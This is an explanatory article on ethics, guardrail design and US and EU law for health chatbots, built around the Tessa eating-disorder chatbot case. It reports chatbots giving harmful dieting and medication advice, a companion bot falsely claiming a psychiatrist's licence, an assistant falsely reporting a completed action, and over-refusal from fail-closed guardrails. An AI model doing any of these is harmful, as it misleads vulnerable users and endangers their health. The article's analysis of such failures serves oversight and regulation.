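# Ethical norms and rule-based oversight for conversational health assistants

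## What is a conversational health assistant, and what is a rule-based ethical layer?

A conversational health assistant is software that discusses health with people in text or speech. Some choose from replies that people wrote in advance. Others compose every reply with a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a given text. Either kind can give bad advice, and users are often ill or frightened.

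An ethical layer is a separate component that checks the assistant's inputs, replies or actions against explicit rules and can change or stop them. Engineers call any check around a language model a guardrail. An ethical layer is a guardrail with written rules that a clinician or an auditor can read and object to.

There is fairly broad agreement on what the rules should cover. In *Ensuring Safety, Ethics, and Efficacy*, Rizzo and Mozgai (2025) set out an expert panel's recommendations that an assistant should make clear that it is a machine, use people's data for research only if they opt in, base its answers on evidence and admit uncertainty, and pass a user in crisis to human help. These recommendations give four duties: disclosure and consent, accuracy, privacy, and referral, which means directing a user to a clinician, an emergency service or a crisis line. Human clinicians already have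 such duties as part of their profession. In *Ethical implications of conversational agents in global public health*, Luxton (2020) pointed out that most companies market their assistants as sources of information or training, not as replacements for professionals, and so obligations such as the duty to warn are disregarded.

### The main kinds of assistant

Martinengo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Conversational Agents in Health Care*, interviewed 12 specialists and identified 13 ways of classifying these programs, such as by appearance or personality. The most useful for oversight is whether the program produces its replies from a script, with AI, or with a mixture of the two. This literature calls a scripted chatbot "rule-based", but those rules control the conversation and have nothing to do with ethics, so "scripted" is less likely to confuse. The specialists broadly agreed that scripts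 should be the norm in health care, because the developer fixes every turn in advance. The interviews took place between June and September 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The simplest conversational health assistants are scripted symptom checkers, such as NHS 111 online in England, which ask a fixed tree of questions and then advise where to seek care. Hospital voice agents, such as those sold by the US company Hippocratic AI, speak with patients by telephone or at the bedside. They take over routine tasks such as discharge planning, which Luxton listed among the nursing tasks that conversational agents had begun to do.

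General chatbots such as ChatGPT were not made for medicine, but people ask them medical questions. Dedicated health products add access to the user's own records. The current example is Health in ChatGPT, which can use Apple Health data and medical records from US hospital systems. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), the company first tried a separate space for health, then found that more than 70% of the health conversations among people with access took place outside it. OpenAI now lets users bring their records into any chat. This makes rules harder to write, because there is no longer a clear point at which a conversation becomes a health conversation and the health rules should start to apply.

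Mental-health bots offer exercises, education or support. JEM, a scripted bot for people with body-image and eating concerns, is in public use in Australia and Canada. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* presents a survey in which JEM's users rated it highly. Companion bots, which play a character and offer company more than treatment, also count as mental-health bots here. Rizzo and Mozgai mention adolescents who formed unhealthy attachments to such characters.

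Many people use general chatbots for health. OpenAI reported more than 300 million weekly health users in July 2026, up from the 230 million given in its *Introducing ChatGPT Health* at the start of the year. These are the company's own counts, but independent surveys are consistent with them. The Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% of them use chatbots for at least one health purpose, with 25% using them to work out what is causing symptoms and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. In a poll by the health-policy organisation KFF, 29% of US adults had asked an AI tool about physical health in the past year and 16% had asked about mental health. Among adults under 30, 28% had asked about mental health.

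Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analysed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations shared by an opt-in panel of Americans, so its figures don't rely on memory as surveys do. Health was the main subject of 10.2% of the conversations, more than any other subject, and a broader count that included emotional support reached 22%. Health's share peaks at around five and six in the morning, when few clinics are open.

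### The Tessa case

In May 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US non-profit, withdrew a chatbot named Tessa. NEDA had recently announced that it would close its human helpline after more than 20 years, and it had promoted Tessa as a resource. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, asked the bot how it supported people with eating disorders. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Tessa told her she could lose 1 to 2 pounds a week, should eat no more than 2,000 calories a day, and should run a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. Gizmodo reported that Alexis Conason, a psychologist, got similar weight-loss language from the bot.

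Researchers had built Tessa as a scripted bot. In *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*, Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022) describe how they turned an established prevention course into eight conversations for women at risk, on a platform from the company X2AI, later renamed Cass. The scripted replies sometimes praised worrying answers. When the bot asked users when they had felt best about their bodies, one answered that it was when she was underweight and could see her bones. Tessa replied, "It is awesome that you can recognize a moment when you felt confident". The team found such exchanges by reading transcripts with 52,129 user comments, and replaced most of the automatic praise with neutral wording.

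Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, told reporters that in 2022 the company had added an "enhanced question and answer feature" that generates new text, and that NEDA's contract covered it. NEDA's chief executive said that nobody had told the charity about the feature and that it would have refused it. In a statement printed with Cheddar's *How Chatbots Are Replacing Humans on Eating Disorder Help Line*, NEDA also claimed that the bot had been "hacked". Rauws's account of the upgrade makes the hack hard to believe. The cause of an earlier complaint, from October 2022, is less clear. Tessa had told the head of another eating-disorder charity to choose "healthy" snacks over crisps. Cass attributed the line to the script, but the researchers denied having written it.

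Sharp, Torous and West (2023) concluded in *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* that test results for one version of a chatbot may not hold after an upgrade, which seems right. They also argued that Tessa was never truly scripted, because it used an AI algorithm to judge the tone of users' messages. Their evidence was a reply that congratulated a self-loathing user on her "great qualities". But Chan and colleagues list that reply among the standard prewritten ones, so a script can do harm without any AI. Tone detection was part of their fix for that reply.

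One written rule would have stopped the calorie advice, regardless of what produced it. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026), two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology defined four checks for mental-health chatbots. One check forbids giving a numeric target or affirming the behaviour in a conversation about self-harm or disordered eating. The reply Maxwell received contained several numeric targets. The check depends on recognising the context, but on an eating-disorder charity's website the operator could have set the system to treat that context as always present. The "awesome" reply would probably have failed too, for affirming the behaviour. The snack advice is harder to judge because it contains no number and clinicians could disagree about whether it affirms anything. It is also easier to write the right rule in 2026, with Tessa already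 in the literature, than it would have been in 2022.

### From principle to norm to rule

*Using Psychological Artificial Intelligence (Tess) to Relieve Symptoms of Depression and Anxiety* reports that Tess, an earlier X2AI bot, came with an ethical code that drew on a House of Lords report and the American Psychological Association's code of conduct. X2AI taught this code to the organisations that used the bot. A code like this is written for people, and no program can check a draft reply against it and return a yes or a no.

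Medication is a good duty on which to follow the way down from principle to program. At the top is "do no harm", one of the four traditional principles of medical ethics. It leaves nearly everything open, including whether it is harmful to tell a stranger how much ibuprofen to take. One step down is a norm, a general standard of conduct that still needs interpretation in the particular case: *do not direct medication use*. Now the conduct at issue is clear, but two sensible people could still disagree about a reply that summarises the leaflet in the box. The last step is a rule, which is precise enough for a program or an auditor to decide whether the assistant followed it:

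*If a reply names a medication and gives a dose, block it.*

The rule depends on two facts, each true or false, and has one fixed consequence. It allows "Sertraline is an antidepressant that many people take for months" but not "Take 100 mg of sertraline from tomorrow".

"Stop taking your sertraline" also passes because it contains no dose, even though it plainly breaks the norm. *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports a lawsuit in which a family alleges that ChatGPT coached a woman to stop taking her prescribed epilepsy medicine, and that she died afterwards. The clinicians who worked with Lyu and colleagues chose a wider wording, under which a reply must never give a dose *or a taking-instruction* for a medication it names, but may name or explain a drug. An instruction to stop a named drug would most naturally count as a taking-instruction.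 "You can skip the evening tablets" still passes because it names no drug.

The rule also blocks replies it should allow, such as one that correctly repeats the dose printed on a packet of paracetamol. A rule-writer can add a defeater, an "unless" clause that cancels the rule's requirement, such as *unless the reply only repeats the printed label*. But each defeater adds another fact that the program must establish and can get wrong.

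Accepting these losses produces a rule that people can apply consistently. When the two clinicians labelled 94 items independently, they agreed on 93 for the medication check and 76 for the check on referral to a professional. The medication figure somewhat overstates the rule's consistency, because only five of the items were positive for medication.

### How a model writes a reply, and where a layer can act

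A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next, given the conversation so far. The software either picks the most likely token or draws one at random, weighted by probability. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process until the model produces a token that marks the end. If the text so far is "adults usually take ibuprofen in doses of", then "200" and "400" will have high probabilities, because many sentences in the training text continued that way. Developers train the model further on examples of good replies, which shifts the probabilities.

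No step in that loop checks a rule. An operator can put "never give doses" at the top of the conversation, but the program processes this instruction as more text, so it makes the assistant less likely to give a dose without ruling it out. A rule-based layer sits outside the loop and can be placed at three points, which correspond to the input moderation, output moderation and execution checks that *guardscope* (2026) describes in NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for programming such checks.

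A rule-based ethical layer can act on the user's message before it reaches the model. Someone who asks how many of her tablets would be too many may be planning an overdose. Lyu and colleagues count any question about medication quantities as a crisis signal, so the reply must contain a crisis resource such as the 988 line.

The layer can also act on the draft reply before the user sees it, which is when the medication rule applies. In Lyu and colleagues' system, the layer can let the draft through unchanged, add a line of referral, or replace the draft with a fallback message.

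The remaining place to check is the tool call, a request that the model writes for another program to carry out, such as ordering a repeat prescription. The text on the screen reveals little about the call, since the assistant can write "Done, I've sent it" even if it has just sent a medical record to the wrong person. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes guardrails that intercept each proposed call before it runs and then pass it, block it or return it to the model with a correction. *LEANGUARD* (2026) distinguishes between a call that is well-formed and one that is permitted. A prescription order may have every field filled in correctly and still be forbidden because the patient never agreed to it or because the assistant sent the same order an hour ago. To decide whether a call is permitted, the layer needs a trace (an ordered record of the messages, tool calls and consents so far) and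 a runtime monitor (a program that checks each new event against the rules before it takes effect). Consumer products have begun to check tool calls too. OpenAI says that before ChatGPT sends a running partner a training plan based on the user's Apple Health data, extra safeguards check that the sharing matches what the user asked for.

### Facts, verdicts and mistakes

To apply a rule about doses, a system must be able to find a dose in ordinary prose. One option is a fact extractor, which turns free text into the facts that the rules need. Given "Take 400 mg of ibuprofen with food", it outputs that the reply names a medication and gives a dose. The rule then uses these facts to block the reply. The other option is a model judge, a language model that reads the rule and the conversation and decides for itself whether the reply breaks the rule. Given "The 200 mg ibuprofen tablets are cheaper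 at the supermarket", a good judge would answer that this is about price and breaks no rule.

An inaccurate extractor might wrongly find a dose in that supermarket sentence, and the layer would then block a harmless reply. This is a false alarm. The opposite mistake is a miss. For example, if the reply reads "take 50 of sertaline tonight" and the extractor fails to recognise the misspelt drug, the instruction reaches the user.

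Lyu and colleagues compared the two designs using the same model, Llama-3.3-70B, in both roles. As a judge, it called for a crisis resource in 55 of 65 replies that already contained one. As an extractor, it detected a resource in 54 of those 55, so the judge's errors came from applying the rule rather than reading the reply. The judge did better at deciding whether a user was in crisis, with a false alarm rate of 28.4%, compared with 48.1% for the rule-based layer.

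When the text does not settle a fact either way, a fail-closed policy assumes the more cautious value. For example, if it is unclear whether the user is in crisis, the layer proceeds as though she is. This causes over-refusal, the withholding of a reply to a request that was safe to answer. Lyu and colleagues use this policy but say they have no evidence either way on whether it catches crises that the alternatives would miss. Their clinicians chose to keep it after seeing the over-refusal it caused.

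## Which ethical codes and laws apply, and who is responsible?

Most attempts to set ethical standards for health chatbots begin with four principles of medical ethics, which the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out in 1979. Beneficence means acting for the patient's good, and non-maleficence means not harming the patient. Autonomy is the patient's right and capacity to decide for herself, and it covers informed consent, truth-telling and confidentiality. Justice means treating patients fairly.

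In *A Medical Ethics Framework for Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, Fournier-Tombs and McHardy (2023) sorted nine known risks of medical chatbots under these principles in a table. A wrong recommendation violates non-maleficence, and a data leak violates autonomy because it breaches confidentiality. A bot that fails to understand questions about women's health violates both non-maleficence and justice. Under beneficence they put "technological solutionism", where a chatbot is not the best way to help. They meant operators to work through the table as an assessment before launch. They also conceded that each risk may bear on all four principles, depending on the implementation, so the table is more useful as a checklist than for settling hard cases.

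The duties of disclosure, consent and privacy come from autonomy, accuracy mainly from non-maleficence, and referral mainly from beneficence. Justice has no duty of its own, and it is hard to add one as a rule for a single conversation, because a bot that gives men better recommendations than women may never produce a reply that looks wrong by itself. To detect this, the operator would have to send the same questions on behalf of different people and compare the answers.

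The principles also have no fixed ranking. If a user describes hurting herself and asks the assistant not to mention crisis lines again, autonomy is a reason to respect the request and non-maleficence is a reason to refuse it. A clinician can weigh the two during the conversation, but whoever writes an assistant's rules has to decide beforehand.

### Two international frameworks

The World Economic Forum's *Chatbots RESET* (2020) turned principles like these into 75 recommended actions for developers, providers, and regulators. Developers lead the development stage, which includes designing a hand-off for when the AI fails, using tested clinical protocols, and giving the bot a persona clearly distinct from a human. Providers, such as hospitals and insurers, lead the deployment stage, which includes recording the chatbot's mistakes, training staff to intervene, and asking developers for evidence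 that the product works. Regulators lead once use is widespread, with audits of developers' documentation and a common testing framework.

The number of compulsory actions depends on the chatbot's risk. The framework borrows a grid from international device regulators that combines the seriousness of the patient's condition with how much the chatbot's information influences the decision. Type I is the lowest risk and includes booking appointments. A symptom checker that offers no diagnosis is Type II, diagnosis is Type III, and a treatment plan is Type IV. The examples for Type I also include medicine dosage and drug interactions, which contradicts the grid, since it puts even plain information about a critical condition in Type II. This classification also seems too lenient compared with the checks of Lyu and colleagues, whose clinicians singled out doses as something to block.

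In 2024, the World Health Organization (WHO) published guidance on large multimodal models, which are general-purpose models that accept several kinds of input, such as text and images. The guidance distinguishes the company that trains a model, the company that builds a health application on it, and the organisation that deploys the application. The World Economic Forum treats the first two as one developer. The WHO asks developers to involve patients and clinicians from the start and to design for well-defined tasks with the necessary accuracy. It says deployers should keep a model out of settings where its known biases make it unsuitable, and should tell users about its risks and errors.

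The two frameworks, neither of which is binding, differ most on the role of governments. The WHO wants a public agency to assess and approve models for use in health, followed by independent audits after release, with the results published. The World Economic Forum would have regulators take the lead only after a chatbot is in wide use. That sequence might suit a hospital pilot that grows slowly, but the WHO's is better for general chatbots, which hundreds of millions of people were using for health before any health regulator had assessed them.

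### Clinician, product or information source?

Both frameworks leave open whether an assistant that gives personal advice should have the same duties as a clinician. The World Economic Forum's list of gaps in governance includes whether chatbots need to qualify, as doctors do. It also recommended that liability insurance cover "chatbot malpractice" as it covers health-care providers, which suggests it leans towards giving assistants the same duties.

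Fournier-Tombs and McHardy argue that clinicians' duties should apply to health chatbots, because the user's view of the exchange should decide which ethics applies. A health ministry that launches a chatbot may think that public health ethics applies, since it sees itself as sending preventive information to a large population. But the user sees a private conversation about her own body, which may partly or wholly replace a visit to a doctor, so they conclude that medical ethics fits better. Their argument is stronger now than it was in 2023, because an assistant can read a woman's test results and tell her what they mean for her, which no leaflet can do, and she has little means of checking whether it is right.

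The opposing view is that only people and firms can bear duties. A board can withdraw a clinician's licence, and a court can question her and make her pay damages, but a program has no licence or money to lose. Tennessee wrote part of this view into law in April 2026 by excluding AI from the legal definition of a "person", according to the law firm Orrick. If the law did place duties on the assistant itself, a company could blame the assistant when something went wrong. Proponents of this view would instead treat the assistant as a product and hold its maker liable for defects, as with a faulty heart monitor.

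Another version of the opposing view treats the assistant as an information source, like a medical encyclopaedia, whose publisher does not owe each reader a doctor's care. Its best argument is that a full set of clinician's duties would amount to a ban, because a chatbot cannot examine anyone, and that people with no clinician to turn to would lose the most. The Reason Foundation's *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* similarly argues that one of the state laws described below could deny residents a safe and effective new treatment. But a treatment is more than information, and anyone who offers one would normally have to show that it is safe and effective.

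Much of this dispute goes away if we separate what the standard of conduct is from who must meet it. The firm can be responsible for meeting the standard of good clinical practice. The product view is right that someone must be answerable, but that doesn't mean the standard should be low. The encyclopaedia comparison works for a reply that explains what sertraline is, but not for one that uses a person's records to tell her what to do about her sertraline.

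### State limits on AI therapy

American state laws on conversational health assistants mostly concern mental health. In November, Becker's Hospital Review published *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026). The laws are less uniform than that title suggests.

| State | In force | What a company may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada | July 2025 | Offer a system "specifically programmed" to give professional mental health care, or present any AI system as able to give it |
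| Illinois | August 2025 | Offer or advertise therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it |
| Rhode Island | June 2026 | Offer or advertise therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it |
| Vermont | June 2026 | Offer or advertise mental health services unless a professional provides them or they belong to an approved study |
| Tennessee | July 2026 | Advertise or represent an AI system as a qualified mental health professional |
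| Maine | July 2026 | Offer or advertise therapy unless a licensed professional provides it |
| Colorado | August 2026 | Represent an AI system as providing psychotherapy or as equivalent to a licensed therapist |

Illinois, Rhode Island, Vermont and Maine ban the service unless a professional provides it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* was the model and sets fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Maine's governor signed the Maine Legislature's *An Act to Regulate the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in April, and the law firm Morrison Foerster summarises it in almost the same terms. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) lets private parties sue under the state's consumer-protection law.

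Tennessee's law, which is less than a page long, bans only the claim, but LexBlog (2026) points out that it too lets private parties sue. Colorado's law treats companies similarly. The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Restrictions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Relating to Psychotherapy Services* restricts how therapists use AI, but its section on everyone else concerns what they say through a system's "advertising, interface, or outputs". One of its sponsors, quoted by Digital Health Insights, described the law more broadly, as requiring a licensed human to administer all psychotherapy.

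The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) prohibits companies from offering a system built to do what would count as professional mental health care "if provided by a natural person". It therefore applies a clinician's standard to companies, with fines of up to $15,000. It makes no exception for systems supervised by a licensed professional. Nevada also counts prevention as care, so the ban might have covered a bot like Tessa, which delivered a prevention course, unless the operator could show that it was self-help material that did not purport to be professional care.

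Other counts differ because the boundaries are unclear. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, list eight states with laws specifically on mental-health bots, including Delaware and Utah but not Colorado. Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, a survey from an app maker, reports that Utah permits and regulates such bots and that California's AI-therapy bill was vetoed.

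The Nevada chapter of the National Association of Social Workers campaigned for its state's law, and its *AI regulation in Nevada* argues that companies were selling "therapy" without credentials, oversight or accountability. That is a good reason to ban companies from claiming to offer therapy, but a weaker reason to ban the service itself, because many people get their support from general chatbots that nobody sells as therapy. Nevada's ban on the service probably does not cover ChatGPT, which is not "specifically programmed" for mental health care. Illinois defines therapy broadly, as any service to "diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental health, but exempts public self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy. A general chatbot may well fit that exemption. These laws could remove a specialised bot that clinicians helped to design and leave its users with a general one.

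Some of the wording would also cause problems for a rule layer. Illinois forbids licensed professionals to let AI "detect emotions or mental states". Read literally, this ban covers detecting suicidal users, which companion-bot laws in twelve other states require. Rhode Island's version omits the clause.

### Bans on posing as a professional

Several of the companion-bot laws also forbid bots to pose as mental health professionals. Hooper Lundy's *Nebraska and Maine Pass Laws Addressing Chatbots and Mental Health* reports that Nebraska's law covers any conversational service that represents itself as designed to provide professional mental health care. Tobey and colleagues note that Colorado's companion-bot law also forbids bots to pose as other health-care providers, dietitians or attorneys. A separate California law, in force since January 2026, prohibits AI from implying that its health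 advice comes from a licensed human.

A ban of this kind is easy to turn into a rule for an ethical layer: *if a reply states or implies that the assistant is a licensed clinician, block it.* People will still disagree about what "implies" covers, for instance when a bot signs its messages "Dr Emma", but all the evidence is in the text. A program cannot check a ban on the service in the same way, because whether the ban applies depends on who runs the service and whether a professional conducts it. A lawyer can establish those facts about the company once, before launch.

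### Medical-device rules and the EU AI Act

Whether medical-device law applies also depends on what the maker claims. In the United States, software is a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges that intention largely from the maker's statements. Congress exempted general-wellness software in 2016. It also exempted some software that advises clinicians, provided they can check the basis for each recommendation, but this second exemption does not cover software that advises patients.

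A company can still avoid the device rules for a patient-facing chatbot by disclaiming any medical purpose. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Yet many people in the Pew survey used chatbots to work out what was causing their symptoms. When regulators judge a product's intended use by its maker's statements, they give little weight to what users do. They also reward vagueness, since a company that tested its bot as a treatment and said so would face stricter regulation. When the FDA's advisers met in November 2025 to discuss generative mental-health devices, the agency had not yet authorised one.

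Three of the state therapy laws have special provisions for products that the FDA has cleared or authorised. Rhode Island exempts any AI tool that the FDA has reviewed and cleared. Vermont lets a professional use such a product if she prescribes or recommends it. Colorado exempts products with FDA authorisation for delivering behavioural health interventions but, oddly, only if they do not "diagnose or treat mental health disorders". A product that the FDA had cleared to treat depression would therefore not be exempt.

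In the European Union, software that supplies information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually falls into class IIa or higher under the Medical Device Regulation. An independent body must then assess it before sale. The EU AI Act classes AI in such devices as high-risk and adds requirements for risk management, record-keeping and human oversight.

The Act's bans took effect in February 2025, its duties for makers of general-purpose models in August 2025, and its duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI in August 2026. The high-risk duties for medical devices were due in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to that date in May 2026. A general chatbot that disclaims any medical purpose would probably not be subject to the high-risk duties even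 after they take effect. It would mainly have to follow the rules for general-purpose models and disclosure.

### The lawsuits

In May 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion-bot service Character.AI, under the state's medical practice law. The state alleges that one of the service's characters told an investigator that it was a psychiatrist with a Pennsylvania licence and gave an invalid licence number. The company responds that its characters are fictional and that it displays disclaimers saying so. If the allegation is true, the rule in the previous section would have blocked the reply. It is less clear how much a disclaimer should count when the character contradicts it.

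In a private suit against OpenAI, the parents of a 19-year-old who died of an overdose allege that ChatGPT advised him on combining drugs, and that this amounted to practising medicine without a licence. The claim does not depend on whether the chatbot called itself a doctor, so it brings the dispute over the chatbot's status before a court. If the claim succeeded, companies could be liable for much ordinary health conversation, depending on where the court drew the line between advice and information.

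In the largest government action, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026), the states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry. The central charge is about what OpenAI told the public, so the states may not need to prove that a chatbot can practise medicine.

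These are all allegations, but a court has given a preliminary answer on whether a chatbot is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to proceed with a suit against Character Technologies over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its replies. At that stage a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app had contributed to the death.

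A health assistant's missing crisis check looks like a design defect, but a company could argue that bad advice about calories is an expression of ideas. European law will be simpler on this point because a new EU directive counts software as a product from December 9, 2026. An injured person will have to prove a defect and the harm it caused, but not that the maker was at fault.

### Dividing responsibility

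In Illinois, a professional who uses AI keeps "full responsibility for all interactions, outputs, and data use", and Maine has a similar provision. This is less harsh than it sounds because both states limit the AI to supporting work, such as scheduling and notes, which the professional can check before anything reaches the client.

The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026) appears to let AI communicate therapeutically with a client who has an established relationship with a professional and has consented. The professional is then responsible for clinical judgement and "reasonable therapeutic oversight", but not for the design, algorithms or outputs that the vendor controls. The law does not assign responsibility for those to anyone. A patient harmed by an AI reply could find that the professional is not responsible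 for it and that the vendor's terms of service disclaim it.

Colorado law closes part of that gap. Therapists there must take part in real time whenever AI communicates therapeutically with a client, so they have a chance to correct it. Therapists are not liable for defects attributable to the developer or deployer, which fall under consumer-protection law, but the statute does not divide responsibility between the developer and the deployer.

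It makes sense to divide responsibility according to what each party controls. The model maker decides how the model behaves before anyone adapts it, and only the maker knows when the model has changed. The deployer chooses the purpose, the audience and the rules, and can read the transcripts. A supervising clinician knows the patient and should be responsible for decisions about that patient and for ignoring warnings, but not for thousands of replies she had no chance to see.

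In the Tessa case, the vendor, Cass, and the deployer, NEDA, disputed whether NEDA had agreed to the generative feature. Each should be responsible for what it controlled. Cass turned on a feature that could write untested advice, and NEDA promoted the bot to people with eating disorders without a contract requiring notice of changes and without running its own tests after each change.

Responsibility for a general chatbot is usually divided among fewer parties. For example, OpenAI trains the model behind ChatGPT, runs the product and writes its rules, and no clinician supervises the conversation.

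## What must the assistant disclose, and when does it need consent?

Suppose a hospital offers an assistant to a woman who is about to have a knee replaced. The hospital should tell her that the assistant is a machine. If the assistant will also guide her recovery and adjust her painkillers, she has to agree to receive care that way. And if it explains the risks of the operation and records her decision, the hospital is using it to obtain her consent to surgery. A single "I agree" button on a sign-up screen doesn't settle all three.

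Disclosure requires only that the patient notice the message and understand that no person is writing the replies. She does not have to agree to anything. To consent to care through the assistant, she must understand what it will do, how it can go wrong and how to reach a person instead, and then agree by a deliberate act, such as signing a form or answering yes to a direct question. To consent to surgery, she must understand the operation, its risks and the alternatives. She makes that agreement with her surgeon, even if a program did all the explaining.

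### Disclosure laws

Legislators in 37 US states introduced about 126 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). Existing laws differ in who must disclose and when. California's law has applied since January 2025 to clinics and hospitals that use generative AI to write to patients about their health (AGORA, *California Assembly Bill 3030*, 2024). Utah's law covers mental-health chatbots (Utah Code, *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health*, 2025), and Texas's covers health-care providers and government agencies (Texas Business and Commerce Code, *Artificial Intelligence Protection*, 2025). Twelve states have also passed the companion-bot laws mentioned earlier, which mainly concern bots that keep up a relationship with the user.

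| Law | When the user must get the notice | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030 | At the top of a letter or email, throughout an online chat or video, and at the start and end of a call | Messages that a licensed provider has read and reviewed; scheduling, billing and other administration |
| Utah, mental-health chatbots | Before first use, after seven days without use, and whenever the user asks | Tools that only give scripted output or only connect people with a therapist |
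| Texas, health care | By the date of the first service or treatment | In an emergency, the notice can wait until it is reasonably possible |
| Companion-bot laws in 12 states | At the outset in some states, repeatedly in others | Bots for business or other narrow purposes, except in Hawaii |

California decided late to exempt reviewed messages from the disclaimer. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 3030* analyses an earlier draft, which kept the disclaimer on these messages and let it mention the review. That draft would have told patients more, but the final version gives busy clinics a reason to have somebody read the replies, without specifying how carefully. Unreviewed messages must carry the disclaimer and explain how to contact a human.

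Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care* describes three later California laws that add to AB 3030. The governor signed them in autumn 2026, and they take effect on January 1, 2027. Under one of them, a large business must let customers reach a person when they contact customer service, though some communications by hospitals are exempt.

Texas requires the notice even when a reasonable consumer would realise she was dealing with an AI. But the statute is loose about timing and allows the notice to be given through a hyperlink. Read literally, it would let a clinic put a link on a registration form in January and have a voice agent phone the patient in June. The law firm Reed Smith calls the wording "clunky" and expects the authorities to insist on disclosure before or at the time of the interaction. The Texas Medical Association complains in *Physicians Must Disclose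 AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* that the law does not make clear how doctors should disclose. A separate Texas law, described in the Texas Academy of Family Physicians' *New Texas laws require health care providers to disclose AI use*, requires practitioners to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis, even if the patient never interacts with the AI.

The health provisions of the California and Texas laws apply to health-care providers, so neither law covers a company that offers a general chatbot to the public. Some companion-bot laws will cover such companies. Tobey and colleagues point out that laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska will apply from 2027 to any bot that simulates human conversation. Washington's law goes furthest on content, requiring a bot's provider to prevent it from telling any user that it is human.

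Utah's exemption for scripted tools is harder to defend, because a lonely user can also mistake a well-written script for a person. The exemption would have covered the original, scripted version of Tessa.

### When the user forgets the notice

Utah's seven-day rule requires a repeat notice only for people who have been away for a week. Someone who talks to the bot every evening sees the notice once and then only if she asks, even though she is probably the user most at risk of coming to treat the bot as a person.

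JD Supra's *AI Chatbot Regulation* (2026) describes another approach, the periodic break reminders required by California's companion-bot law. For users the operator knows are minors, the reminders come every three hours of continuing conversation. That helps in a very long session but does nothing for a teenager who chats for twenty minutes a night. A permanent on-screen label, which AB 3030 requires for online chat, covers both cases, although people tend to stop noticing such labels.

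### Does disclosure change trust or behaviour?

In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to sales calls from human workers or a chatbot. The chatbot sold as much as proficient workers when it didn't disclose that it was a chatbot, but purchases fell by almost 80% when it did so before the conversation.

People seem to respond less favorably to AI in medical advice as well as in loan sales. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed 2,280 people the same advice under different labels. When the label named an AI, either alone or working with a doctor, participants rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it. The cases were imaginary, so the effect could be smaller or larger for patients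 with real symptoms.

*Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality* (Donner, Knauer and colleagues, 2025) reports on 36 patients preparing for hip replacement at the Charité hospital in Berlin. Most said they would prefer a human clinician with less accurate information to a more accurate AI on its own. The study was small, relied on stated preferences, and did not isolate the effect of disclosure.

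These results give operators a commercial motive to disclose late or in small print. They also strengthen patients' claim to be told, because they show that people would decide differently if they knew. Disclosure will lead some patients to ignore good advice because of its label. An honest operator can make this less likely by telling patients what a clinician has checked.

### A disclosure duty as a rule

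Utah's statute is already close to a rule that a program could apply. A version for an ethical layer might read:

*If the user is opening the assistant for the first time, or seven days have passed since the last notice, or the user asks whether this is an AI, the next text on the screen must begin with "I am an AI, not a person", unless the user's message suggests immediate danger to life, in which case the emergency contact comes first and the notice follows in the same reply.*

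The trigger is the same as Utah's except that it counts the days since the last notice instead of the last visit, so a user who visits every night gets a reminder every week. The required notice is a fixed sentence that the layer can insert by itself, so nobody has to judge whether the model's own wording was "clear and conspicuous".

The exception is adapted from the Texas provision for emergencies, but it only lets the assistant put the notice later in the reply. A person in crisis still needs to know she is talking to a machine, because otherwise she may mistake it for a human and wait for it to send help.

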